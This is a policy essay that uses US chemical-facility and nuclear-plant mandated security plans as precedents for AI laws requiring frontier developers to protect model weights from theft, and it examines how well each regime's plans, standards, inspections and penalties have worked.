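# Mandated Security Plans for Chemical and Nuclear Facilities as Precedents for AI Model Security Laws

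## What a mandated security plan is, and why AI laws now ask for one

A security plan is a firm's written account of how it will protect a site or an asset against deliberate attack or theft. Many firms write one voluntarily. When the law mandates a plan, the firm must assess its own risks, write down its protective measures and carry them out. The United States has required such plans for nuclear facilities and high-risk chemical facilities, and several governments now require something similar from the companies that build the most capable AI models.

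The chemical program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), started as a page and a half in a spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress enacted it in October 2006, after five years without progress, according to an article for the Federal Bar Association (2008). DHS screened chemical plants and required the high-risk ones to submit a vulnerability assessment and a site security plan, but let operators choose their own security measures, as Quality Digest reported when the rule came out. The program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023.

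The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, also requires security plans. It goes further than DHS did by specifying the attacker a plan must defeat (the "design basis threat") and testing plans at power plants with mock attacks.

California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws on "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Laws of this kind require large developers to write and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how they manage severe risks, including how they protect their models from theft.

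The AI laws are too new to show whether making a firm write a security plan makes theft or attack less likely to succeed, but the chemical and nuclear regimes have run long enough to provide some evidence.

### What there is to steal

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they hold almost everything it has learned. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describing weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

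The research organization RAND (2024) calls that file a developer's crown jewels, because it condenses all the data, computing power and research that went into training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both are old models by now, but anyone who copies a model's file still avoids the cost of training it. To run the model, a thief then needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it, and thought that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

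A model's weights can also run on computers its developer does not own. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. That arrangement was lawful, but a thief with suitable hardware would face no additional technical obstacles to running stolen weights.

Theft of model weights can be harder to notice than theft of chemicals because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The thief can then make further copies that work as well as the first. Police may recover a stolen drum of chemicals, but a developer cannot recall copied weights or switch them off. The copies also lack the filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own service. Models whose developers deliberately publish the weights already show the consequences. They are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight, according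 to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and it cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The size of the file helps the defender. RAND put frontier models at terabytes, and moving terabytes out of a network unnoticed takes some doing. Against that, customers expect the model to be available online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold it. (Distillation, the subject of eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), is a separate problem: a rival copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers and never touches the weights.)

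A developer has strong commercial reasons to guard its model file even without a law. The case for a law is that a theft may harm everyone else much more than it harms the developer. Dieterle and Zaiac, in *R Sheet on Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, similarly argue that chemical firms have incomplete incentives to account for the national security costs of their business. RAND makes the same distinction for AI, between protecting intellectual property and protecting the public from what a thief might do with the model.

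### Three ways to write the rule

Take a quarry with a locked store of explosives, and a regulator who wants thieves kept out of it.

The regulator could prescribe a specific measure, such as a steel door of a given thickness with two locks of a given grade. An inspector can check this quickly. But if thieves learn to defeat the locks or come in through the roof, they can empty the store even though the quarry complies with the rule.

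The regulator could instead set the required result. For example, it could require the store to hold out for thirty minutes against two people with power tools, and let the quarry decide how to achieve this. The inspector then has to be able to measure the result, either by staging a break-in or by relying on a calculation. If the required result is simply "no thefts", measurement is even harder, because ten years without a theft could be due to good locks or to nobody having tried to steal anything.

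Or the regulator could require a plan. The quarry must then work out how someone might get in, write down how it will stop them, train its staff, check that the measures work and revise the plan when things change. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, gives "Engage in threat and risk analysis" as sample wording for such rules in a slide presentation. The inspector's job changes again, from measuring a door to judging the quality of the quarry's analysis.

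*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) calls these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation, and matches each to a stage of a firm's activity. Management-based rules apply first, when the firm plans, technology-based rules apply when it acts, and performance-based rules apply when it produces results.

Actual regimes mix the three types, and their labels can mislead. CFATS had 18 goals, such as controlling access, that each facility undertook to meet through its own plan. Their name, "risk-based performance standards", suggests the second type, but *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) lists chemical facility security as an example of management-based regulation.

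### When a planning mandate suits the problem

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between types of regulation depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If it can easily measure the result, it should require a particular result. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can work out once what firms should do and require it of all of them. Planning mandates are most useful when results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly. In these cases, firms also tend to know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong on their premises, and a planning mandate uses that knowledge.

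Food safety is one example. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Processing plants also vary too much for one set of procedures to suit them all. So US regulators required each processor to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits for those points and keep records.

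Changing threats are a better reason to require security plans for model weights than differences between firms are. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI in general suits this kind of regulation very well because its uses are so varied, but their examples range from self-driving cars to social media. Weight theft is a much narrower problem, and the small number of developers who face it guard broadly similar files. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016) argued that cyberattack methods change so fast that any fixed list of security measures becomes outdated. It recommended studying the successes and problems of CFATS before extending the approach to computer networks. Security is also hard to measure, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

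Suiting the problem is only half of it, because a firm must also want to plan honestly and then follow through. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. Let *Cp* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative and which the firm learns only once it has done the planning. *E(M)* is the gain it expects beforehand. *P1* is the expected penalty for having no plan, and *P2* the expected penalty for having one and ignoring it. The firm plans if *E(M) − Cp* is greater than *−P1*. Having planned, it carries the plan out if *M* is greater than *−P2*. With both penalties at zero there are four possibilities:

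| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Is carrying out the plan worth it? | What the law must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. It also demands the most from the regulator, which must be able to judge the analysis as well as check the follow-through.

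They use a numerical example to show a problem with the third row. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, *E(M)* is $100,000, and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. This is close to the normal situation in security, because a thorough search for weaknesses mostly finds problems that cost money to fix. A firm that must search anyway has a reason to search less thoroughly, or to leave out of the plan whatever an inspector is unlikely to notice.

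Early evidence from food safety partly supports this. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Yet it also found *Salmonella* in meat roughly 10 to 60% less often than before the planning rules, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, but mediocre plans may still do some good.

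### Accidents and adversaries

*Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation*, a short note by Coglianese, lists security breaches with plane crashes, nuclear meltdowns and building fires as events that regulators try to prevent. That grouping may be harmless when deciding who should write the rules, but not when predicting whether a plan will work, because a thief, unlike a food contaminant such as *Salmonella*, might study a plant's hazard analysis for omissions.

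If a plant has ten valves that might leak, engineers can estimate from past failures how often each one fails. Replacing nine of them removes most of the risk, because the tenth does not start to corrode faster. But a security plan that closes nine of the ten ways into a building may stop only a careless burglar. One who has time to look around will use the tenth, so the plan may reduce the risk very little.

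Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can use information about the defender's preparations to decide where to strike. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too unlikely to succeed, and picks the one in the middle. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker's response to it has reduced the probability of the top attacks to zero.

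The best way to spend a protection budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an adversary. *Nature plays with dice - terrorists do not* (Golany and colleagues, 2009) shows with a mathematical model that spending against chance should be concentrated on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while spending against an adversary should be spread to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. A plan that is sensible for leaks can therefore protect poorly against thieves, even if the firm wrote it in good faith.

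It also weakens the argument that companies know more than the government. A chemical company knows its own pipes better than any official does, but it may know much less than an intelligence agency about who wants to break in and with what equipment. That is a reason for the government to specify what kind of attacker to plan for, as the NRC does.

Brown and Cox point out that deterrence plays no part in the analysis of engineering failures but matters in security, where credible information about countermeasures may persuade an attacker not to try. A security plan could in principle work without ever facing an attack, though it would then be very hard to tell that the plan had worked.

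Most research on planning mandates concerns pollution and accidents. For example, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) covers about 31,000 manufacturing plants. The chemical and nuclear security regimes are therefore a closer test of a law meant to stop thieves.

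## How the chemical facility rules worked

Three legal texts governed CFATS. Section 550 of the 2007 DHS appropriations act directed DHS to set performance standards and require vulnerability assessments and security plans. It covered only sites that DHS judged to be high-risk (Congressional Research Service, 2007). DHS set the procedure in a regulation, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress then replaced section 550 with the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014*, which kept most of the regulation and added some procedures. The regulation is still in the code, but DHS has had no power to enforce it since July 2023.

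A hypothetical company illustrates the steps. It sells water-treatment chemicals from a warehouse at the edge of a town, employs twelve people, and keeps ten steel cylinders of chlorine, each holding 150 pounds.

### Which chemicals and sites counted

In November 2007, DHS published a list of 322 "chemicals of interest," each with a threshold quantity and usually a minimum concentration. DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) required any site at or above a threshold to report. The staff who drew up the list had little time and borrowed heavily from other agencies' lists, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran CFATS for DHS in the program's last years. DHS had still not revised the list by 2018, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal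 programs for Congress.

The thresholds depend on what an attacker might do with the chemical. DHS worked with three threats:

- **Release.** An attacker sets off a toxic cloud, fire or explosion at the site.
- **Theft or diversion.** An attacker steals the chemical, or gets it by deceit (for instance by posing as a customer), and uses it as a weapon somewhere else.
- **Sabotage.** An attacker tampers with the chemical so that it explodes or gives off poison later, for example in transit.

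Of the three risks, chemical theft most resembles the theft of model weights, because the harm happens away from the site, in a place the thief chooses.

The same chemical can have one reporting threshold for theft and another for release. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a fact sheet on the most commonly reported chemicals, lists chlorine at 500 pounds for theft and 2,500 for release, and nitric acid at 400 and 15,000. The theft thresholds are probably lower because a release mostly harms people who live nearby, whereas a thief can carry a smaller amount into a crowd. A warehouse with 1,500 pounds of chlorine in cylinders must report it for theft but not for release. The theft thresholds apply only to chemicals in containers made for transport, such as cylinders, and not to those in fixed tanks. For certain chemical weapons, a site must report once its combined holdings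 reach 100 grams.

Congress exempted some sites no matter how much of a chemical they held. These were public water systems, wastewater treatment works, facilities under the federal maritime security law, Defense and Energy Department sites, and sites whose security the NRC regulates. The town's waterworks could therefore buy all ten cylinders from the warehouse and store them without a CFATS plan.

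### The survey and the tiers

A company that acquired a threshold quantity had 60 days to complete an online survey called the Top-Screen. The company reported the site's location, which chemicals it held, the amounts, and how it stored them. A person designated by a company officer had to attest that the answers were accurate. If a company ignored the survey, DHS could presume the site was high-risk, order the company to respond, and eventually fine the company or shut down the site.

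DHS then calculated a risk score from the likely consequences of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the threat. According to GAO, for theft, DHS assumed that a terrorist had already obtained the chemical and estimated the worst harm the chemical could do at an unspecified place off the site. DHS used the score to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, to assign it to one of four tiers, with tier 1 the highest risk.

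Most companies had nothing further to do. Just over 40,000 facilities had filed surveys by June 2018. By February of that year, DHS had assessed 29,195 facilities with a new scoring method and rated 3,500 of them, or 12%, as high-risk. By 2023, about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 US facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals were rated high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026.

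Suppose DHS puts the warehouse in tier 3. The company could still leave the program by keeping less chlorine. If it kept only three cylinders and took more frequent deliveries, it would hold 450 pounds, which is under the theft threshold, and could ask DHS to reconsider. Between 2007 and 2015, more than 3,000 facilities left the high-risk group after removing, reducing or changing their chemicals or processes, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017), an earlier report with the same main title.

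### Writing the plan

If the company keeps its ten cylinders, it has 90 days from DHS's notice to submit a vulnerability assessment. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the assessment to identify what an attacker might want, who might attack (outsiders, insiders, or outsiders with inside help), where the site is weak, how likely an attack is to succeed, and what could be done about it. The warehouse manager might write that the cylinders stand in an open yard behind a chain-link fence, nobody is there from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m., the key is usually left in the forklift, and any driver can sign out a cylinder alone.

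The company then had 120 days from a further notice to submit its site security plan. The plan had to address every weakness in the vulnerability assessment, which gave companies an incentive to under-report weaknesses, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. The 2014 act required, where practicable, input from at least one employee with relevant knowledge of security and, at unionized sites, from a union representative. A company could also use an "alternative security program", such as one from a trade association, if DHS found it equally good. In tiers 1 to 3, this program could replace the plan but not the vulnerability assessment.

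DHS judged plans against 18 risk-based performance standards:

| Standard | What the facility had to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Perimeter | Secure and monitor the boundary of the site |
| 2. Site assets | Secure and monitor restricted areas and likely targets |
| 3. Access | Screen people and vehicles as they enter |
| 4. Deter, detect and delay | Notice an attack early and slow it down enough for a response |
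| 5. Shipping, receipt and storage | Secure and monitor hazardous materials at each of these points |
| 6. Theft and diversion | Deter theft or diversion of dangerous chemicals |
| 7. Sabotage | Deter sabotage by insiders |
| 8. Cyber | Deter cyber sabotage, including by preventing unauthorized access to control systems |
| 9. Response | Write and practise an emergency plan, with help from police and other first responders |
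| 10. Monitoring | Maintain and test alarms, communications and other security equipment |
| 11. Training | Train and drill staff |
| 12. Personnel surety | Check the backgrounds of staff and of some visitors |
| 13. Elevated threats | Increase protection when the general threat rises |
| 14. Specific threats | Address any threat or weakness that DHS identifies at that site |
| 15. Incident reports | Report significant security incidents to DHS and the police |
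| 16. Suspicious activity | Investigate and record incidents and suspicious behaviour |
| 17. Organization | Make particular officials responsible for security |
| 18. Records | Keep records of training, drills, incidents and audits |

Facilities in higher tiers had to meet the standards more strictly (Congressional Research Service, 2007). But the standards contain almost no numbers. They do not specify how long a door must hold or how many attackers to expect. In a 2020 seminar, CISA told operators guarding against theft at tier 1 to maintain "a high likelihood" of detecting an attack, without giving a probability.

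The warehouse's manager can choose how to meet them. The manager might move the cylinders indoors into a locked steel cage with an alarm that alerts a monitoring company, instead of putting a better fence around the whole yard. DHS officials told GAO that inspectors would probably make a similar suggestion to a large campus, which could put barriers around the chemicals rather than a fence around the perimeter.

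### What DHS could refuse

The 2014 act barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it contained or lacked any particular security measure, but required DHS to reject any plan that failed the performance standards. The regulation already contained the same prohibition, but said only that DHS "may" reject a plan that fails the standards. According to CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, Congress chose performance standards because each chemical facility faces different security challenges.

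If the warehouse's plan included no cameras, DHS could not reject it for that reason alone. But if the plan also had no alarm and no night guard, nobody would learn of a break-in until morning, and DHS could reject it for failing to detect an attack. DHS then had to explain the deficiency in writing and consult the company, which could fix it with a camera, a motion sensor or a guard. DHS could recommend any of these but could not require a particular one. Its handbook of suitable measures, *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009), describes them as "possible, nonexclusive examples" and not as conditions of compliance.

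DHS had more control over what the plan had to deal with. It could make a company redo its vulnerability assessment to cover a new kind of attack, and the company had to change the plan to match. It could identify a threat to one site under standard 14, and the regulation let it add standards. When some commenters objected that the draft guidance reached beyond the listed chemicals, DHS replied that neither section 550 nor the regulation limited a plan's security measures to those chemicals. The bar also mattered less where a standard was specific. For example, standard 12 requires measures to check criminal history, so a plan without such a check would fail the standard.

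DHS could override an approved plan only in an emergency. If it found an imminent threat of death or serious injury, the act let it order a site, without a hearing, to take "appropriate emergency security measures" or to stop work.

On paper, DHS had plenty of power to demand better security, but it had to argue its case site by site, and it was hard to prove that an ordinary plan was inadequate. Because the standards set no number for delay or detection, the warehouse and its inspector could reasonably disagree about whether one alarm on one cage was enough. If the company appealed, DHS had the initial burden of proof. Representatives of 3 of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS officials attributed this to the flexibility of the standards and the variety of sites. Both may be right, since a rule that lets each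 site choose its own measures will lead to different results at different sites.

### Computers and staff

Standard 8 covers cybersecurity, mainly to stop people from using computers to cause physical damage. Most of its examples are industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. It also mentions critical business systems, which matter more to the warehouse because an intruder who can edit its orders could have chlorine delivered to a false address. A CISA fact sheet (2019) also lists plans for keeping computer systems running and recovering them after a disaster. The standard does not mention the theft of information, so even the cyber part of CFATS is only a loose precedent for protecting model weights.

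The rules on staff are closer to what an AI developer would need, because an insider can get past most locks. Standard 12 applies to employees, and where appropriate to unescorted visitors, with access to restricted areas or critical assets. The company must verify their identity, check their criminal history and their right to work, and take measures to identify anyone with terrorist ties. A private employer can arrange the first three checks itself but has no access to the government's terrorist watchlist. In 2015 CISA therefore started a Personnel Surety Program, which gave companies four routes, as GAO sets out:

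1. The company sent names, dates of birth and similar details to CISA, which checked them against the watchlist.
2. The company relied on a check that another DHS program had already made.
3. The company used an electronic reader to verify a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a biometric card that the Transportation Security Administration issues.
4. The company looked at a badge from any federal program that periodically checks its holders against the watchlist.

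At the warehouse, drivers who already carry the transport card could use the third or fourth route, and the company would send CISA the details of the storeroom staff. A bookkeeper who never goes near the cage would need no check.

The fourth route was the weakest because it depended on someone at the gate recognizing a forged or expired badge. Congress nevertheless made a visual check sufficient in the 2014 act and required facilities only to consider other ways of verifying a badge. It also barred DHS from demanding information about anyone who was not going through the Personnel Surety Program, unless DHS had identified that person as a terrorism risk. People who thought a company had submitted inaccurate information about them could seek a correction.

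### Approval, inspections and penalties

DHS approved plans in two steps. It first read the plan and sent a letter of authorization if the plan looked adequate. Inspectors then visited the site to check that the plan described it accurately and that the security measures were good enough. If they were satisfied, DHS sent a letter of approval, and the company had to carry out the plan. An approved plan could include measures that the company had not yet installed, so a warehouse could be approved while its security cage was still on order.

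After approval, inspectors checked repeatedly for compliance. CISA officials told GAO that these inspections were supposed to happen every two years, although GAO reported in 2017 that no frequency was mandated. Inspectors normally gave 24 hours' notice. The company also had to audit its own compliance every year. It had to file a new survey two years after approval if the site was in tier 1 or 2, or three years after approval if it was in tier 3 or 4, and within 60 days of any material change to the site.

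GAO staff observed two compliance inspections. At one site, the inspectors toured the fence, tested the access controls and asked the local police and fire departments whether they had received the emergency plan. At the other, they tried key cards on the building that held the chemicals and had staff demonstrate how a delivery worked. GAO describes no mock attack at either site. Inspectors can confirm on such visits that a measure exists and works, but not whether a determined thief could get around it.

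Inspectors sometimes found that a security measure listed in a plan did not exist. One site's plan listed a chain-link fence and an alarmed gate to the cage where it kept its chemicals, and inspectors could find neither. DHS ordered the company to correct this, and it did. That was one of only two such orders after 3,553 compliance inspections between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018. DHS officials said the number was low because they preferred to work with companies to fix problems.

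Penalties were slow because the 2014 act required DHS first to notify the company of a violation and offer to consult, then to issue an order with a deadline of up to 180 days. DHS could fine the company or close the site only if the company remained in violation or violated the rules repeatedly. The regulation sets the maximum fine at $41,093 a day. From fiscal year 2015 to mid-2018, apart from those two corrections, DHS issued five orders to four facilities for failing to submit a survey or an acceptable plan, and the penalties totaled $38,691.88, less than the maximum for one facility for one day. The expected fine for ignoring a plan (*P2* in Coglianese and Lazer's model) was close to zero, so any real deterrent had to come from the threat of closure or from the inspections themselves.

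Outsiders could add little pressure. Plans, assessments, inspection records and DHS's letters were all "chemical-terrorism vulnerability information", which only people with a need to know could see. Companies had to mark every page and keep paper copies in a safe or similar container, and the material was exempt from freedom of information requests. DHS could share it with local officials and emergency services. The secrecy was meant to keep lists of a site's weak points from thieves, but it also meant that the warehouse's neighbours could not read its plan, and the act gave them no right to sue over it. Employees were better placed, because the act required DHS to take their reports of violations in confidence and prohibited employers from retaliating.

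### The checklist option

In the 2014 act, Congress also offered facilities in tiers 3 and 4 an alternative to designing their own security plans. Under the Expedited Approval Program, DHS published specific measures, 157 by GAO's count, that a company could adopt to meet the standards. For instance, Standard 13 requires a site to increase protection when the threat rises. Under the published measures, the site must start doing so within eight hours of notification.

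As a tier 3 facility, the warehouse could tick the boxes that applied and have its owner certify the plan under penalty of perjury. It would have up to twelve months to put any missing measures in place, and it could replace a listed measure if it explained why the substitute was as good. DHS could reject the plan only if it was deficient on its face. DHS would not conduct an authorization inspection, and its first inspectors would come about a year later. But the company would get only one attempt. If DHS found an error that made the plan deficient, the company would have to go back to the standard process.

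By April 2017, 2 of the 2,496 eligible facilities had used the option, and one of those had since dropped out because DHS no longer considered it high-risk. Both were small operations that stored a single chemical of interest and had no experienced security staff. A contractor for one of them estimated that the facility had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees.

The low take-up is only weak evidence that companies would choose to design their own security if they had both options from the start. When the option became available in June 2015, DHS had already approved standard plans or alternative programs for about 61% of the facilities in the two tiers, and most of the others had submitted theirs, so few had any reason to start again. The prescribed measures may still have played a part. GAO reported that DHS officials and 6 of the 11 industry organizations it interviewed thought the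 measures had probably discouraged companies.

The checklist was also stricter than many standard plans. It required a site to search every vehicle before letting it in, whereas a site with its own plan might search a random sample. DHS officials explained that they required this because they could not judge from paper alone whether a company's random searches would work. For the warehouse, this could mean inspecting each delivery van every morning, which may well cost more than hiring a consultant.

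## How the nuclear security rules work

The NRC determines who might attack the nuclear sites it licenses companies to run, whereas DHS largely left each chemical facility to work this out for itself.

### The design basis threat

The design basis threat describes the attacker that licensees must be able to defeat. It has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's FAQ, and the agency revises it when the threat changes. One version covers sabotage that could release radiation, and the other covers theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon.

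eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current text of both. The saboteurs that a power plant must be able to defeat:

- attack by force, stealth or deception, in one group or several, through one entry point or many;
- are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to destroy;
- carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and have vehicles for land and water;
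- have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the attack.

The plant must also protect against a truck bomb, a boat bomb, an insider acting without outside help, and "a cyber attack". The published rule does not describe the cyberattack further.

The published text also doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the truck bomb. The NRC gives licensees those details in restricted documents. If the public rule required a plant to defeat six attackers, a group planning an attack would know to bring seven, which is the problem Brown and Cox describe. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the NRC has chosen a realistic number.

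NRC staff propose changes to the threat based on intelligence, and the agency's commissioners decide whether to adopt them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the commissioners issued a tougher version by order in April 2003. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, its 2007 final rule, then added similar requirements to the regulations, drawing on what the agency had learned from carrying out the orders.

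### The threat of theft

Only two sites the NRC regulates must also defend against the theft version: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. Both process highly enriched uranium.

The requirement applies to anyone holding a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the formula:

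grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

The threshold is 5,000 grams, with each gram of plutonium counted as 2.5 grams. A site therefore reaches it with 5 kilograms of uranium-235, 2 kilograms of plutonium, or a mixture such as 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 800 grams of plutonium. Uranium-235 counts only in highly enriched uranium, where it makes up at least 20% of the uranium, so ordinary power plant fuel does not count.

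The regulation describes thieves and saboteurs with almost exactly the same training, weapons and inside help. A saboteur only has to reach the right equipment and can succeed without surviving, but a thief also has to get out with the material, which gives the guards a second chance to stop the attack. Someone who copies an AI model's weights over a network does not have to get out of a building, so a developer may not get that second chance.

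### Four plans for one site

A power plant must have four security plans, as eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* sets out:

1. The physical security plan describes the barriers, alarms, searches and guards, and how they meet the rule at that particular site.
2. The training and qualification plan covers how the licensee prepares its security staff and checks that they are competent.
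3. The safeguards contingency plan covers what the guards do when an attack starts.
4. The cybersecurity plan covers the plant's computers and networks.

Together, the plans must ensure that the plant can always detect, assess, intercept and stop an attack up to the level of the design basis threat. The aim is to prevent significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

To plan for this, the licensee identifies "target sets", each the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to that result. Suppose a reactor can cool its core with either of two pumps. Destroying one pump would not cause core damage, so the target set is the pair. The guards can lose one pump building and still prevent core damage if they hold the other. The licensee must also consider cyberattacks when identifying target sets, because an intruder might disable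 one pump by computer while a gunman destroys the other.

This analysis makes the plan more specific than a list of weak points because guards can use it to see which losses the plant can withstand. The analysis depends on engineers finding every combination before an attacker does.

### Watching the insiders

Because the design basis threat includes inside help, each plant must run an insider mitigation program. The program combines physical security and cybersecurity with rules on staff access and fitness for duty. The access rules require identity, criminal history and credit checks, a psychological assessment, and training for staff to notice and report odd behavior. The fitness-for-duty rules require random drug and alcohol tests and limit working hours.

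Many of these checks continue after hiring. A manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area (where the most important equipment is) at least every 31 days. Plants share databases of people who have been refused access, so that each plant can check whether another has turned an applicant away. An alarm operator cannot switch off a sensor without the agreement of an operator in a second alarm station, so that one corrupt operator cannot disable it alone.

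However, the regulation requires a plant to apply a two-person rule in vital areas only in response to a credible threat to that site. At other times, an employee with approved access may be alone with vital equipment.

### Computers and secret documents

A separate section, 10 CFR 73.54, governs the cybersecurity plan. It requires the plant to protect the computers and networks used for its safety, security and emergency functions against attacks up to the design basis threat. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) calls this section performance-based. Licensees can meet it by following NRC or industry guidance.

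Like the cyber standard for chemical plants, this one mainly protects equipment. The rules on "Safeguards Information", the NRC's category for security plans and similar documents, are a closer precedent for model weights because they protect files from theft. They normally require a licensee to keep these documents on a stand-alone computer, with no connection to any network that unauthorized people can use. The licensee must lock the computer's removable disk in a security container when nobody is using it.

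A developer could apply that rule to an old model kept as a backup, but not to one that customers use online.

### How a plan binds the licensee

An applicant for a reactor operating license submits its security plans with the application, and the NRC reviews them before granting the license. The applicant must implement the security requirements before bringing fuel into the plant's protected area. Under CFATS, by contrast, a company could already have chlorine on site when it filed its first survey.

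Once the NRC has approved the plans, the licensee must follow them. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), the licensee can change a plan without prior approval only if the change does not make the plan less effective, and it must report the change within two months. If the change would make the plan less effective, the licensee must first apply for a license amendment.

A plant can, for example, move a camera to get a better view of a fence and report the change afterwards. To cut its armed responders from fourteen to twelve, it must either show that the smaller force protects the plant equally well or ask for permission. The weak point is that the licensee makes the first judgment about which kind of change it is making. The detailed procedures for carrying out a plan do not need approval either, although NRC staff can inspect them.

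The NRC can also revise the requirements for every plant at once. After its 2003 orders, licensees rewrote their plans, and the Commission finished approving the new plans on October 29, 2004, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). That was 18 months after the orders issued in April 2003.

The NRC can respond to violations by imposing fines, ordering a plant to shut down, or modifying, suspending or revoking its license. The expected penalty for ignoring a plan (Coglianese and Lazer's *P2*) can therefore be very large, because a power plant earns nothing without a license. DHS could also close a chemical site, but usually only through a slower process.

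### A mixture of three kinds of rule

The NRC does not rely on plans alone. The same regulation that requires them also prescribes dozens of specific measures and sets a result.

| Type of rule | Examples from the reactor security regulation |
|---|---|
| Plan (management-based) | Analyze the site, identify target sets, write the four plans and correct failures |
| Prescribed measure (technology-based) | Keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times; put vital equipment behind at least two physical barriers; have two people search each vehicle at outer checkpoints, one of them armed; light certain outdoor areas to 0.2 foot-candles or use low-light technology |
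| Required result (performance-based) | Prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage by attackers up to the design basis threat |

Some of the requirements are very detailed. The inside of the central alarm station must not be visible from outside the protected area's perimeter, and a plant with a railway line into the protected area must fit a derailer, remove a piece of track or restrict access to the sidings. DHS could not require any such measure in a chemical facility's security plan. A nuclear licensee can ask to use a substitute but must show that it protects the plant equally well.

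Each part of the rules makes up for a weakness in the others. An inspector can check the minimum of ten armed responders by counting them, without judging anyone's analysis. But ten may be too few at a large site, so the licensee must also work out how many it needs and write that number into the plan. Because both the count and the analysis could be wrong, the NRC tests the site's defenses with mock attacks.

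The nuclear rules combine security plans with armed responders, mock attacks and the threat of losing a license, which also makes them an awkward precedent for AI laws that rely mainly on a plan. If nuclear plants are well protected, the reason may be those other measures and not just the plans.

### Attackers that licensees need not defeat

Under 10 CFR 50.13, a reactor applicant does not have to provide protection specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted this rule in 1967, after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida raised the possibility of an attack from Cuba. The idea is that the military is responsible for defending the country against its enemies, and that a power company could not do it.

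The boundary of the exemption is hard to draw, because a terrorist group can also be an enemy of the United States. The NRC has drawn it mainly according to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Licensees must stop attackers up to that level, and the government is responsible for anything stronger. A rule for AI developers with the same exemption would not require them to plan for theft by a foreign intelligence service.

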